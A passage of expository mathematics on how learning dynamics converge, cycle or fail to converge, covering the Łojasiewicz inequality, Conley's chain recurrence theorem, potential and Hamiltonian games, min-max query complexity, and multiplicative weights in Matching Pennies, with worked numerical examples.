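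The hat is infinitely differentiable but not analytic. An analytic function equals its Taylor series near every point, as polynomials, exponentials and sines do. All the hat's derivatives are zero on the unit circle, so its Taylor series there is also zero, but the function is positive just inside the circle.

Łojasiewicz proved that near any point $x^*$ an analytic function satisfies

$$\|\nabla f(x)\| \ge c\,|f(x)-f(x^*)|^{a}$$

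for some $c>0$ and some exponent $a$ with $0\le a<1$. The gradient can become small only where the value is already close to $f(x^*)$, and the inequality limits how small. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition is the case $a = 1/2$, with $f_{\min}$ in place of $f(x^*)$ and required everywhere.

The inequality limits how far gradient flow can travel. Suppose that a trajectory keeps coming back close to $x^*$, and shift $f$ so that $f(x^*)=0$. The flow moves at speed $\|\nabla f\|$ and lowers $f$ at the rate $\|\nabla f\|^2$, so for each unit of distance it lowers $f$ by $\|\nabla f\|$, which is at least $cf^a$. Lowering $f$ by a small amount $df$ then takes a distance of at most $df/(cf^a)$. Adding these distances up, from the current value down to zero, gives

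$$\text{distance still to travel} \;\le\; \frac{f(x)^{1-a}}{c\,(1-a)}$$

as long as the trajectory stays in the region where the inequality holds. For $f(x)=x^2$, with $c=2$ and $a=1/2$, the bound is $|x|$, which is exactly the distance to the minimum.

For any distance $\rho > 0$, there is a moment when the trajectory is within $\rho/2$ of $x^*$ and the bound is also below $\rho/2$. From then on, the trajectory stays within $\rho$ of $x^*$. This holds for every $\rho$, so the trajectory converges to $x^*$. For an analytic function, the only alternative is that the trajectory has no accumulation point and runs off to infinity.

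The hat narrowly fails the test. Along its spiral, the length of the gradient approaches $f$, so the exponent would have to be 1. The distance needed to lower $f$ by $df$ is then about $df/f$, and these distances sum to infinity as $f$ goes to zero.

Absil and colleagues extend the result from gradient flow to algorithms. They consider sequences of points that move only when the value of $f$ changes, and where each step lowers $f$ by at least a fixed multiple of the gradient length times the step length. If $f$ is analytic, any such sequence either converges to a single point or diverges to infinity. The limit need not be stationary, because the steps can shrink so quickly that the algorithm stalls where the gradient is nonzero. Ruling this out requires a separate proof that the gradient tends to zero.

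A rest point of gradient flow is stable if trajectories that start close enough to it stay as close to it as we like. Absil and Kurdyka (2006) prove in *On the stable equilibrium points of gradient systems* that, for an analytic function, the stable points are exactly the local minima. If the function is infinitely differentiable but not analytic, a local minimum can be unstable, and a stable point need not be a local minimum.

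Łojasiewicz's argument relies on a single function whose decrease bounds the distance travelled. In gradient descent-ascent, one player moves down the gradient of a payoff while the other moves up it, so the payoff need not decrease. *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics* (2026) shows that conditions of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz type are not enough for convergence in this setting. When each player controls a single variable, they do guarantee convergence from starting points close enough to a critical point, provided that the payoff varies with each player's variable when the other player's variable is fixed at its value at that point.

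### The average of the states so far

A theorem about the time average $\frac1T(x_1+\dots+x_T)$ does not belong in the table, because the average is a different object from the current state. If the states converge to a point, their average converges to the same point, but the average can also converge when the states do not. For example, if the states alternate between 0 and 1, their average tends to 1/2.

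The average can also have properties that none of the late states share. On the hat, the points at 1, 2, 3, ... radians spread evenly round the circle, so their average tends to the centre. The centre is a local maximum of the function that the process is minimising, with value 0.37, while the values at the points tend to zero. This cannot happen with a convex function, because its value at an average of points is never higher than the average of its values at those points.

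Game theorists sometimes say that play "converges weakly" to an equilibrium when only its average converges. Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, object to calling this convergence, because by the same reasoning the moon, which keeps orbiting the earth, would converge to it.

### Two definitions for games

In a game there is no common objective whose value could converge, and the natural target is the set of Nash equilibria. Let $\phi(x,t)$ be the state that the players reach after time $t$ if they start from the strategies $x$. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, distinguish several definitions of convergence for such a dynamic, among them these two:

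- **(A) Nash convergence.** From every starting point $x$, $\phi(x,t)$ has a limit as $t$ grows, and the limit is a Nash equilibrium.
- **(B) Uniform Nash convergence.** (A) holds, and there is a Lyapunov function $L$, with values between 0 and 1, such that $L(\phi(x,t)) < L(x)$ for all $t>0$ whenever $x$ is not a Nash equilibrium.

Biggar and colleagues warn that definition (A), the obvious one, allows a loop of equilibria joined by trajectories, with none of the equilibria stable. Norton's $\cos^2\theta$ rule gives an example if we treat the circle as the rim of a disc and time as continuous. The angle $\theta$ grows at the rate $\cos^2\theta$, and the distance $r$ from the centre grows at the rate $r(1-r)$. The rest points are the top of the rim, the bottom of the rim and the centre of the disc. Suppose that these are a game's Nash equilibria. Every trajectory ends at one of them, so (A)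 holds, yet none of them is stable. States near the centre move outwards, a state just to the left of the top slides down to the bottom, and a state just to the right of the bottom climbs to the top. Players who occasionally made small mistakes could therefore go round the rim for ever.

Definition (B) excludes this loop, since $L$ would have to be both lower and higher at the top than at the bottom. It also guarantees that some equilibria are stable. $L$ must reach its lowest value at an equilibrium, because everywhere else it can still fall. If that equilibrium is isolated, trajectories that start close to it have only slightly higher values of $L$, and they cannot leave without $L$ increasing.

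Neither definition requires the dynamic to stand still at a Nash equilibrium, but Biggar and colleagues show that this can be required without loss of generality. It is enough to multiply the speed of movement by a continuous function that is zero exactly at the Nash equilibria, such as exploitability. Players then follow the same paths and slow down as they approach an equilibrium.

A condition on rest points alone would be too weak to guarantee convergence. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) point out in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* that a dynamic can have exactly the Nash equilibria as its rest points and still cycle.

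### Conley's theorem

If a dynamic does not converge to Nash equilibria, we can still ask what it does converge to. In two dimensions, a trajectory that stays in a bounded region approaches a rest point, a cycle, or a loop made of rest points and the trajectories that join them. In three or more dimensions, it can also be chaotic.

Conley (1988), in *The gradient structure of a flow*, found a description that holds in any number of dimensions, by allowing for small errors. An $\varepsilon$-chain is a sequence of states in which each state lies within $\varepsilon$ of the place where the dynamic would have taken the previous one. Papadimitriou and Piliouras compare this to a computer simulation in which an adversary chooses the rounding errors. A state is chain recurrent if, however small $\varepsilon$ is, some $\varepsilon$-chain leads from the state back to itself. (In continuous time, at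 least one unit of time must pass between jumps. Otherwise tiny jumps in quick succession could lead anywhere.)

Rest points and cycles are chain recurrent, and so is every point that a trajectory keeps approaching. Under Norton's $\cos^2\theta$ rule the whole circle is chain recurrent, because a jump past each fixed point, however small, keeps the chain going round. Under the $\cos\theta$ rule only the top and bottom points are chain recurrent.

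Conley's theorem concerns any continuous dynamic on a compact space, which for strategies means a closed and bounded set. It guarantees a continuous function that falls along every trajectory outside the chain recurrent set. Norton sketches the proof for dynamics that proceed in steps:

1. An attractor $A$ is a closed set that the dynamic maps onto itself and that draws in a whole region around it. Its repeller $A^*$ consists of all states whose trajectories do not approach $A$.
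2. A state is chain recurrent exactly if, for every attractor, it lies in $A$ or in $A^*$. A state outside both moves into the region around $A$, and sufficiently small jumps cannot bring it back out. Conversely, if a state cannot return to itself by $\varepsilon$-chains for some $\varepsilon$, then the states that such chains can reach from it surround an attractor that draws it in but does not contain it.
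3. Each attractor has a continuous function $g$ that is 0 on $A$, 1 on $A^*$ and strictly falling along trajectories in between. To build it, start with the distance to $A$ divided by the sum of the distances to $A$ and $A^*$. This ratio may rise for a while along a trajectory, so replace it with the highest value that it will reach from now on, which can never rise. A weighted sum of these values over all future steps then falls strictly.
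4. The attractors can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Conley's function is the sum of $2g_n(x)/3^n$ over all of them. It falls whenever one of the $g_n$ falls, which happens at every state that is not chain recurrent.

At a chain recurrent state every $g_n$ is either 0 or 1, so the sum, written in base three, has only the digits 0 and 2. Two such states have the same sum exactly when arbitrarily small errors can lead from each to the other. States connected in this way form a chain component.

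Step 3 uses the entire future of each state, as did the trivial descending quantity in the discussion of long steps. The theorem therefore proves that a Lyapunov function exists without giving a practical way to compute it. It guarantees only set-wise convergence to the chain recurrent set, so how useful it is depends on the size of that set.

### Gradient flow and Matching Pennies

The chain recurrent set of a gradient flow usually consists of the critical points, but this does not follow merely from the objective falling everywhere else. Papadimitriou and Piliouras recount a counterexample by Conley, in which every point on the edge of a square is at rest and every point inside moves straight down. Height falls along every moving trajectory, and each trajectory ends at a rest point. Yet small jumps along the edge lead from the bottom of the square back to the top, so the whole square is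 chain recurrent. If the edge were a game's set of Nash equilibria, this dynamic would satisfy definition (B). Biggar and colleagues also describe a stronger definition, (C), which requires $L$ to be constant on every connected piece of the equilibrium set and so excludes this example. The impossibility theorem for learning rules uses (C).

The square has a rest point at every height, but a smooth enough objective does not have critical points at every level, because by Sard's theorem its critical values have measure zero. Suppose that $x$ is not critical and that the flow stays in a bounded region. As the flow leaves $x$, the objective falls through some level that contains no critical point. At that level the flow lowers the objective at no less than some fixed rate, so small enough jumps cannot bring it back above that level. So $x$ is not chain recurrent. On a bounded region the argument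 applies even to the Mexican hat, where the trajectory circles for ever but the chain recurrent set contains only critical points. *Chain recurrence, semiflows, and gradients* gives conditions on the objective that guarantee this result, and a three-dimensional example where it fails.

In games, Papadimitriou and Piliouras work with the replicator dynamic, in which the probability of each action grows in proportion to how much more the action earns than the player's current average. In Matching Pennies this gives

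$$\dot p = p(1-p)(4q-2), \qquad \dot q = -q(1-q)(4p-2)$$

where the dots stand for rates of change. These are the gradient steps of the first section, made continuous and scaled so that the probabilities never leave the range from 0 to 1.

The quantity $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$ stays constant along every trajectory, and play that starts with both probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 follows a closed loop around the equilibrium. All of these states are therefore chain recurrent. The chain recurrent set is closed, so it also contains the edges and corners of the square of strategies, which makes it the entire strategy space.

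Small errors can also carry play from one loop to another. If play follows the loop through $p=0.6$, $q=0.5$, and an error raises player 1's probability by 0.001 once per lap as play passes this point, then after 300 laps play is on the loop through $p=0.9$, $q=0.5$. Errors in the other direction can bring it back. The whole square is therefore one chain component, and Conley's function is constant on it. Papadimitriou and Piliouras prove the same for every two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions.

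They find the opposite in potential games, where the change in one function gives each player's gain from changing strategy alone. Common-interest games are the simplest case. In potential games, the chain recurrent set consists only of the rest points of the replicator dynamic. These include all the Nash equilibria but also every combination of pure strategies, because the dynamic never starts using an action that has probability zero.

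The result for Matching Pennies also follows from a map of the players' incentives, in which an arrow leads from one pair of pure strategies to another whenever a single player gains by making the switch. In Matching Pennies the arrows form a cycle through all four pairs. *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* proves that if every pair in a game can be reached from every other by following the arrows, all of the game's strategy combinations are chain recurrent under the replicator dynamic.

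## Why separate improvements do not add up in a game

Two players each control one number, $x$ and $y$, and start at the point (1, 1). Both take one gradient step of size 0.1 at the same time.

Suppose both players want to make $x^2+y^2+xy$ small, starting from (1, 1) with a step size of 0.1. The slope is 3 in each direction, so the point moves to (0.7, 0.7), and the shared value falls from 3 to 1.47. If only one player had moved, the value would have fallen to 2.19, a gain of 0.81. Two such gains make 1.62, but the actual fall is 1.53. The difference of 0.09 comes from the term $xy$ and equals the product of the two moves, $0.3\times0.3$. It shrinks with the square of the step size, so for short steps the separate gains nearly add up.

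Now let $x$ minimise $xy$ while $y$ maximises it, starting from (1, 1) with step size 0.1. Both slopes are 1, so $x$ falls to 0.9 and $y$ rises to 1.1. If only $x$ had moved, the value would have fallen from 1 to 0.9, and if only $y$ had moved, it would have risen to 1.1. When both move, the value becomes 0.99, because the two improvements cancel and leave only the product of the moves, −0.01. The players have also moved away from (0, 0), the game's only equilibrium, and their squared distance from it has grown from 2 to 2.02.

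This procedure is gradient descent-ascent. With step size $s$ it reads

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - s\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + s\,x_t$$

and squaring and adding gives

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2 = (x_t - s y_t)^2 + (y_t + s x_t)^2 = (1+s^2)\,(x_t^2+y_t^2),$$

because the cross terms $-2sx_ty_t$ and $+2sx_ty_t$ cancel. Every step, from every starting point except the equilibrium itself, takes the players further out. With $s=0.1$ they need about 63 steps to go once round the equilibrium, and finish the lap 37% further away. With $s=0.01$ a lap takes 628 steps and adds 3%. Minimisation had a threshold, $2/L$, below which every step helps. There is no such threshold here.

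A short calculation shows why smaller steps do not help. Let player $i$ have a cost $f_i$, and let all players step down their own gradients with step size $\eta$. To first order, player $i$'s cost changes by

$$-\eta\,\|\nabla_i f_i\|^2 \;-\; \eta\sum_{j\ne i}\nabla_j f_i\cdot\nabla_j f_j$$

where $\nabla_j$ is the gradient with respect to player $j$'s own variables. The player's own step contributes the first term, which is never positive. The sum is the effect of everyone else's steps on player $i$, and it can have either sign and any size. If all players share one cost, every term in the sum is a square and works in the same direction as the first. With two players and opposite costs, $\nabla_j f_i = -\nabla_j f_j$, so the opponent's gain counts in full against player $i$. Both effects are proportional to $\eta$, so reducing $\eta$ leaves their ratio unchanged. This is how a player's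 cost can rise while the player follows the gradient of that very cost, a point that Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues make in *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*.

### A loop of improving moves

If the players take turns instead of moving simultaneously, each move does improve the mover's payoff, but in Matching Pennies this is still not enough for play to converge to the equilibrium.

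| Current pair | Who switches | New pair | Mover's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads–heads | player 2 | heads–tails | −1 to 1 |
| heads–tails | player 1 | tails–tails | −1 to 1 |
| tails–tails | player 2 | tails–heads | −1 to 1 |
| tails–heads | player 1 | heads–heads | −1 to 1 |

After four improvements, each worth 2 to the player who switches, the players are back at heads–heads, where they began. Each has gained 4 from its own switches and lost 4 from the opponent's. No function of the two strategies can increase at every one of these moves, even slightly, because it has the same value at heads–heads at the end as at the start.

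Loops of this kind also give a complete test of whether a finite game has a single function that changes by exactly the mover's gain whenever one player switches strategy. Yildiz (2024) states in the lecture slides *Potential Games* that such a function exists if and only if the movers' gains add up to zero round every closed path. Checking the four-move loops is enough. Matching Pennies has one four-move loop, and its gains add up to 8, so the game has no such function.

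### Games with a potential

Monderer and Shapley gave the games that pass this test their name in 1996. A game is a potential game if there is one function $\Phi$ of everybody's strategies such that

$$\Phi(s_i', s_{-i}) - \Phi(s_i, s_{-i}) = u_i(s_i', s_{-i}) - u_i(s_i, s_{-i})$$

for every player $i$, every pair of strategies $s_i$ and $s_i'$ open to that player, and every choice $s_{-i}$ by the others. In a common-interest game the shared payoff itself will do for $\Phi$.

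The Prisoner's Dilemma also has a potential, though this is less obvious. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting gains 2 if the other cooperates (5 instead of 3) and 1 if the other defects (1 instead of 0). So we can set $\Phi$ to 0 at mutual cooperation, 2 when exactly one player defects and 3 at mutual defection. The potential is highest where each player earns 1 and lowest where each earns 3. This can happen because a change in the potential reflects only the payoff of the player who switches, not the effect on the others, so players can raise the potential with every switch and still all end up with lower payoffs.

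In a finite potential game, every path of single-player improvements ends. The proof has four steps:

1. Players switch one at a time, and only when the switch raises the switcher's own payoff.
2. Each switch then raises $\Phi$ by the same amount, so play can never return to a combination of strategies that it has left.
3. There are finitely many combinations, so the path must stop.
4. It can stop only where no player gains by switching alone, which makes the last combination a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies.

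The proof that policy improvement terminates has the same structure. The potential also gives the telescoping sum used in the descent argument, because the movers' gains along a path add up to the difference in $\Phi$ between its endpoints.

Rosenthal had used the argument in 1973 for congestion games, in which players choose resources, such as roads, whose cost depends only on how many players use them. Let $d_r(k)$ be the cost per user of resource $r$ when $k$ players use it, and let $n_r$ be the current number of users. The potential, as Hoefer writes it in *Pure Nash Equilibria*, is

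$$\Phi = \sum_r \sum_{k=1}^{n_r} d_r(k)$$

and since these are costs, improving moves lower it. Suppose that three drivers can take a road that needs 10 minutes per car on it or a detour that always takes 25. With all three on the road, each needs 30 minutes and $\Phi = 10+20+30 = 60$. One driver moves to the detour and saves 5 minutes, and $\Phi$ becomes $10+20+25 = 55$. The two who stay now need 20 minutes each, so nobody else wants to move. The move saved the three drivers 25 minutes altogether, but $\Phi$ registers only the 5 that the mover saved.

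The theorem does not guarantee a short path. Computing a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem of finding a local optimum through improvements that are easy to find. Such searches can take an enormous number of steps.

The theorem also covers only moves made one at a time. If the two drivers from the earlier example, one keeping left and one keeping right, both switch in every round, they never agree, although they would if only one of them switched. Short gradient steps avoid this kind of overshoot for the same reason that the 0.09 in the opening example was small.

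### Testing a smooth game

For players with continuous variables and smooth costs, write $w$ for the list of all players' variables, and collect each player's gradient of its own cost into one vector, the joint gradient field

$$\xi(w) = (\nabla_1 f_1, \dots, \nabla_n f_n).$$

When every player takes a gradient step, $w$ moves by $-\eta\,\xi(w)$. If $\xi$ is the gradient of a single function $\phi$, this is gradient descent on $\phi$. The descent lemma then applies to $\phi$, so the step-wise guarantee still holds.

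Whether $\xi$ is such a gradient can be read off its Jacobian $J$, the table of slopes whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is $\partial\xi_a/\partial w_b$. If $\xi=\nabla\phi$, the entries of $J$ are second derivatives of $\phi$. The order of differentiation does not matter for these, so $J$ is symmetric. Conversely, suppose $J$ is symmetric everywhere, and define $\phi$ by adding up slopes along the straight line from the origin to $w$:

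$$\phi(w) = \int_0^1 \xi(tw)\cdot w\,dt$$

Differentiating with respect to $w_a$ gives the integral of $\xi_a(tw) + t\sum_b w_b\,\partial\xi_b/\partial w_a$. By symmetry we can replace $\partial\xi_b/\partial w_a$ with $\partial\xi_a/\partial w_b$, and the integrand becomes the derivative of $t\,\xi_a(tw)$ with respect to $t$. Its integral from 0 to 1 is $\xi_a(w)$, so $\nabla\phi=\xi$.

The two opening examples have

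$$J = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{for the shared cost } x^2+y^2+xy, \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{for } xy.$$

The entries that involve only one player's variables are always symmetric, so only the entries that link two players can make the matrix asymmetric. In the second matrix, raising $y$ by 1 raises $x$'s slope by 1, while raising $x$ by 1 lowers $y$'s slope by 1.

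Symmetry is slightly stricter than descent requires. Monderer and Shapley's definition also allows a positive weight for each player, so that when one player moves, $\phi$ changes by a fixed multiple of that player's change in cost. For example, the costs $f_1 = x^2+xy$ and $f_2 = 2y^2+2xy$ give a Jacobian with rows (2, 1) and (2, 4), which is not symmetric. Doubling the first player's cost makes it symmetric, with $\phi = 2x^2+2xy+2y^2$. Joint gradient steps on the original costs still lower this $\phi$ if they are short enough, because each player moves downhill on it, though the first player's step is half as long as a gradient step on $\phi$ would be.

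### Splitting the Jacobian

Most games are neither like the shared cost nor like $xy$. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric one,

$$J = S + A, \qquad S = \tfrac12(J+J^{\mathsf T}), \qquad A = \tfrac12(J-J^{\mathsf T}),$$

where $J^{\mathsf T}$ is $J$ with its rows and columns exchanged, and there is only one way to write it so. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, proposed sorting games by these two parts. Games with $A=0$ everywhere are the potential games. Games with $S=0$ everywhere they called Hamiltonian games, after the equations of classical mechanics that keep a system's energy constant.

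A Hamiltonian game conserves the quantity

$$H(w) = \tfrac12\|\xi(w)\|^2.$$

The gradient of $H$ is $J^{\mathsf T}\xi$. Players who follow the field in infinitely small steps move with velocity $-\xi$, so $H$ changes at the rate $-\xi\cdot J^{\mathsf T}\xi$. This equals $-\xi\cdot S\xi$, because $v\cdot Av=0$ for an antisymmetric matrix $A$. The rate is therefore zero when $S=0$, as in the game on $xy$. There the field is $(y,-x)$ and $H$ is $\tfrac12(x^2+y^2)$, so the players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. A step of positive length along the tangent ends outside the circle, which accounts for the factor $1+s^2$.

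The same formula covers games with a symmetric part, where $H$ can fall. A gradient field cannot have a closed orbit, because $\phi$ would have to fall along the whole orbit and still return to its starting value. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, call the lack of a gradient flow the fundamental difference between learning in games and single-agent learning.

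It is tempting to equate Hamiltonian games with zero-sum games. The two coincide when the costs are bilinear, as $xy$ is, and the variables unconstrained, but Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) give examples in *Differentiable Game Mechanics* that separate them:

- With costs $x(y-b)$ and $-(x-a)y$, the players circle the point $(a,b)$, although their costs add up to $ay-bx$, which is not constant unless $a$ and $b$ are both zero.
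- With costs $x^2+y^2$ and $-(x^2+y^2)$ the game is zero-sum, yet it has the potential $x^2-y^2$, and every short step lowers it.

In the second example the players' interests could not be more opposed. But neither player's slope depends on the other's variable, so each faces a fixed problem of its own. Opposed interests alone do not destroy a potential. That takes incentives that shift with the other player's choice, and shift in ways that do not match. (With more than two players the label "zero-sum" hardly restricts anything, as Letcher and colleagues also remark: any game becomes zero-sum if we add a bystander whose cost is minus the sum of everybody else's.)

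### Finding the end of the path

A potential also helps in the search for a solution, because its value measures progress. Daskalakis and colleagues explain the difference this makes with long paths of improving moves on functions whose slope in each variable is always 1 or −1. If both players minimise the function, its value drops by one for every unit of distance travelled, so the distance from the start to any later point can be calculated from the values at the two points. If one player minimises and the other maximises, the value falls during one player's moves and rises during the other's, so the same few values recur along the whole path and reveal almost nothing about position. The path can also form a loop, as in Matching Pennies, where player 1's payoff runs 1, −1, 1, −1 and back to 1.

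This problem arises when training generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Letcher and colleagues point out that the two networks' losses are not a useful guide to the quality of the images.

Daskalakis and colleagues proved the query counts mentioned earlier, which make this contrast precise. One query returns the function's value and gradient at one point. Let $f$ be $L$-smooth with values between $-B$ and $B$. At an approximate local minimum, no move of length at most $\delta$ lowers $f$ by $\varepsilon$ or more. At an approximate local min-max point $(x,y)$, no such move by the minimiser lowers $f$ by $\varepsilon$ or more, and no such move by the maximiser raises it by that much.

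If $\delta$ is below $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/L}$, both kinds of point always exist on a closed and bounded convex set. This guarantee depends on the restriction to short moves. On the unit square, the function $(x-y)^2$ has no exact min-max point, because the minimiser does best by matching $y$ and the maximiser does best by moving away from $x$. But every pair with $x=y$ is an approximate local min-max point, since the slopes there are zero and a short move gains almost nothing.

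| | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| Approximate local minimum | at most of order $BL/\varepsilon$ |
| Approximate local min-max point | exponentially many in at least one of $1/\varepsilon$, $L$, $G$ and $d$ |

Here $G$ bounds the slope of $f$ and $d$ is the number of variables. The upper bound comes from applying the telescoping argument to gradient descent with a projection back onto the allowed set, where the total fall is at most $2B$. The lower bound holds for every algorithm that learns about $f$ only through queries, and does not depend on unproved conjectures.

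For several years this result did not cover games in which the players have separate strategy sets, as they do in most games. The hard examples of 2020 used constraints that tie the players together, so that the moves open to $x$ depend on $y$. These linked constraints were essential to the 2020 bound, which holds even for functions that are concave in $y$. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) points out that such functions need only polynomially many queries when the constraints are separate.

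Joint constraints were hard to remove because proofs of this kind usually make one player copy the other. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) explain in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that this fails when the players have opposite objectives, since anything that rewards one for staying close rewards the other for moving away. They used the distance between the players to encode bits instead of enforcing copying. A group of $x$ variables far from its matching group of $y$ variables stands for 1, and a close pair of groups stands for 0. This let them prove that the problem is PPAD-hard for separate constraints too, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless a widely held conjecture fails. The four-author paper adapted the construction to queries. At any approximate solution of its objective, either the bits satisfy a circuit of logical gates containing a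 black box, or the midpoint of some matched pair is an approximate fixed point of another black-box function. Finding either one takes exponentially many queries.

Every algorithm is now known to need a number of queries exponential in some power of $d$ on $[0,1]^d\times[0,1]^d$ when the accuracy $\varepsilon$ shrinks like a power of $1/d$. This holds even if the algorithm can query second and higher derivatives and do unlimited computation between queries. Whether it also holds for fixed $\varepsilon$ is still open.

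The exponential gap between minimising one function and solving a game appears only as the number of variables grows. If each player controls one number between 0 and 1, checking every point of a grid finds an approximate solution with on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ queries. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) proves that every deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ queries. A single player with one number needs only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ queries, by bisecting the interval, so two easy problems still combine into a harder one. But minimising one function of two variables also takes polynomially many queries in $1/\varepsilon$.

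Min-max optimisation can be hard even when the objective is simple. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, prove PPAD-hardness for quadratic objectives on a box. The Jacobian of such a game is the same at every point, so without the box, finding a point where all slopes vanish would only require solving linear equations. The hardness must therefore come from the boundary.

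The query bound limits what step-wise guarantees can achieve. Suppose a learning rule for all smooth min-max problems provably lowers some quantity $V$ by at least $\kappa$ at each update until the players reach an approximate solution. If $V$ starts $R$ above its lowest value, the rule needs at most $R/\kappa$ updates. When each update uses only a few queries, the query bound implies that $R/\kappa$ is exponentially large in the worst case. So for any choice of $V$, either $\kappa$ is tiny or $R$ is enormous.

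### Progress without a potential

That consequence concerns a guarantee for all smooth min-max problems at once, so a particular game without a potential may still have a Lyapunov function. A Lyapunov function only has to fall along the path the players actually take, whereas a potential must match every player's own gains.

Add a little curvature to the game on $xy$, so that $x$ minimises and $y$ maximises

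$$f(x,y) = \tfrac{c}{2}\,(x^2 - y^2) + xy, \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix}c&1\\-1&c\end{pmatrix}.$$

$J$ is not symmetric for any value of $c$, and no choice of positive weights makes it symmetric. But a joint gradient step of size $s$ multiplies the squared distance from (0, 0) by $(1-cs)^2+s^2$. With $c=1$ and $s=0.1$, the point (1, 1) moves to (0.8, 1), and the squared distance falls from 2 to 1.64. The distance falls at every step, from every starting point, as long as $s$ is below $2c/(1+c^2)$. It falls fastest when $s=c/(1+c^2)$, where each step multiplies the squared distance by $1/(1+c^2)$.

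| Curvature $c$ | Largest useful step size | Steps needed to cut the distance to 1%, at the best step size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.198 | 926 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | about 92,000 |
| 0 | none | never |

The guarantee is step-wise in the first three rows, but the step size it requires shrinks quickly as the antisymmetric part comes to dominate. Balduzzi and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from cycling, because even where gradient steps converge, the rotation may require step sizes too small to be practical.

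Chasnov and colleagues prove a local version for any number of players. Suppose $S$ is positive definite near an equilibrium, meaning that $v\cdot Sv>0$ for every nonzero $v$. Let $\alpha$ be the square of the smallest eigenvalue of $S$ over a ball around the equilibrium, and let $\beta$ be the largest eigenvalue of $J^{\mathsf T}J$ over the same ball. If all players use the step size $\sqrt\alpha/\beta$, each step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by at most $1-\alpha/\beta$. The proof expands the square, as we did for $xy$, and does not require $J$ to be symmetric. In the game above with $c=1$, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=2$, so the step size is one half and the factor is also one half, which is the best possible factor. The same argument covers the whole space if the eigenvalues of $S$ are everywhere above a fixed positive number and those of $J^{\mathsf T}J$ are everywhere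 below another. Monotone games require only that $S$ has no negative eigenvalue. They include the game on $xy$, so a guarantee for all of them needs a different learning rule.

The relative sizes of $S$ and $A$ are therefore informative, but they do not determine which learning rule will do well. In *On the Geometry of Games and their Solvers*, Sun, Ma and Mguni (2026) studied two-player games with finitely many strategies, including blends of Rock–Paper–Scissors and a potential game in varying proportions. They trained a neural network to choose a weighted mixture of standard update rules for each game. Performance fell markedly when they replaced the network's internal description of the games with measurements from decompositions of this kind, or even with the proportions used in each blend.

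A Lyapunov function cannot exist if a trajectory returns to where it started, as in the circles on $xy$ or the loops of the replicator dynamic in Matching Pennies.

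## How learners cycle, diverge or become chaotic

The replicator dynamic follows closed loops in Matching Pennies, and the same happens with many other learning rules and in many other games. When the players take discrete steps, the loops become outward spirals, and in games with more actions or players the motion can become chaotic.

### Multiplicative weights and its relatives

A player who uses multiplicative weights raises the probability of actions that do well and lowers the rest. Let $v_a$ be what action $a$ would earn on average against the others' current strategies. After each round the player multiplies the probability of $a$ by $e^{\eta v_a}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

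$$x_a(t+1) = \frac{x_a(t)\,e^{\eta v_a(t)}}{\sum_b x_b(t)\,e^{\eta v_b(t)}}$$

In Matching Pennies, this update multiplies player 1's odds of heads, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{\eta(4q-2)}$. If both players show heads with probability 0.6 and $\eta=1$, the odds rise from 1.5 to 2.24 and $p$ rises to 0.69. As $\eta$ shrinks to zero and the rounds come faster, the update becomes the replicator dynamic, in which $\ln x_a$ grows at the rate $v_a$ minus the player's current average payoff.

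Multiplicative weights belongs to a wider family called follow-the-regularised-leader. Let $y_a$ be the total payoff that action $a$ would have earned so far. The player chooses the mixed strategy $x$ that maximises

$$\sum_a x_a y_a - h(x)$$

where the regulariser $h$ is a strictly convex penalty, which usually favours spreading the probability evenly. Without the penalty, the player would put everything on the action with the highest total. In a two-player game, that action is a best response to the opponent's average past play, and always choosing it is a much older rule called fictitious play. As Mertikopoulos, Hsieh and Cevher (2022), in *A Unified Stochastic Approximation Framework for Learning in Games*, recount, Brown introduced it and Robinson proved that it converges in finite two-player zero-sum games. Her result concerns the players' average play, since in Matching Pennies the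 actions themselves never stop changing.

The table compares the rules for a player with two actions, one of which is 0.5 ahead in total payoff.

| Regulariser $h(x)$ | Learning rule | Probability of the leading action |
|---|---|---|
| $\sum_a x_a\ln x_a$ | multiplicative weights, or the replicator dynamic in continuous time | 0.62 |
| $\tfrac12\sum_a x_a^2$ | gradient steps, as long as no probability reaches zero | 0.75 |
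| none | fictitious play | 1 |

### Why the loops close

To see why $p(1-p)q(1-q)$ stays constant in Matching Pennies, take the logarithm of each half, differentiate, and insert the replicator equations given earlier:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\,[p(1-p)] = \frac{\dot p\,(1-2p)}{p(1-p)} = (4q-2)(1-2p) = -2(2p-1)(2q-1)$$

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\,[q(1-q)] = \frac{\dot q\,(1-2q)}{q(1-q)} = -(4p-2)(1-2q) = +2(2p-1)(2q-1)$$

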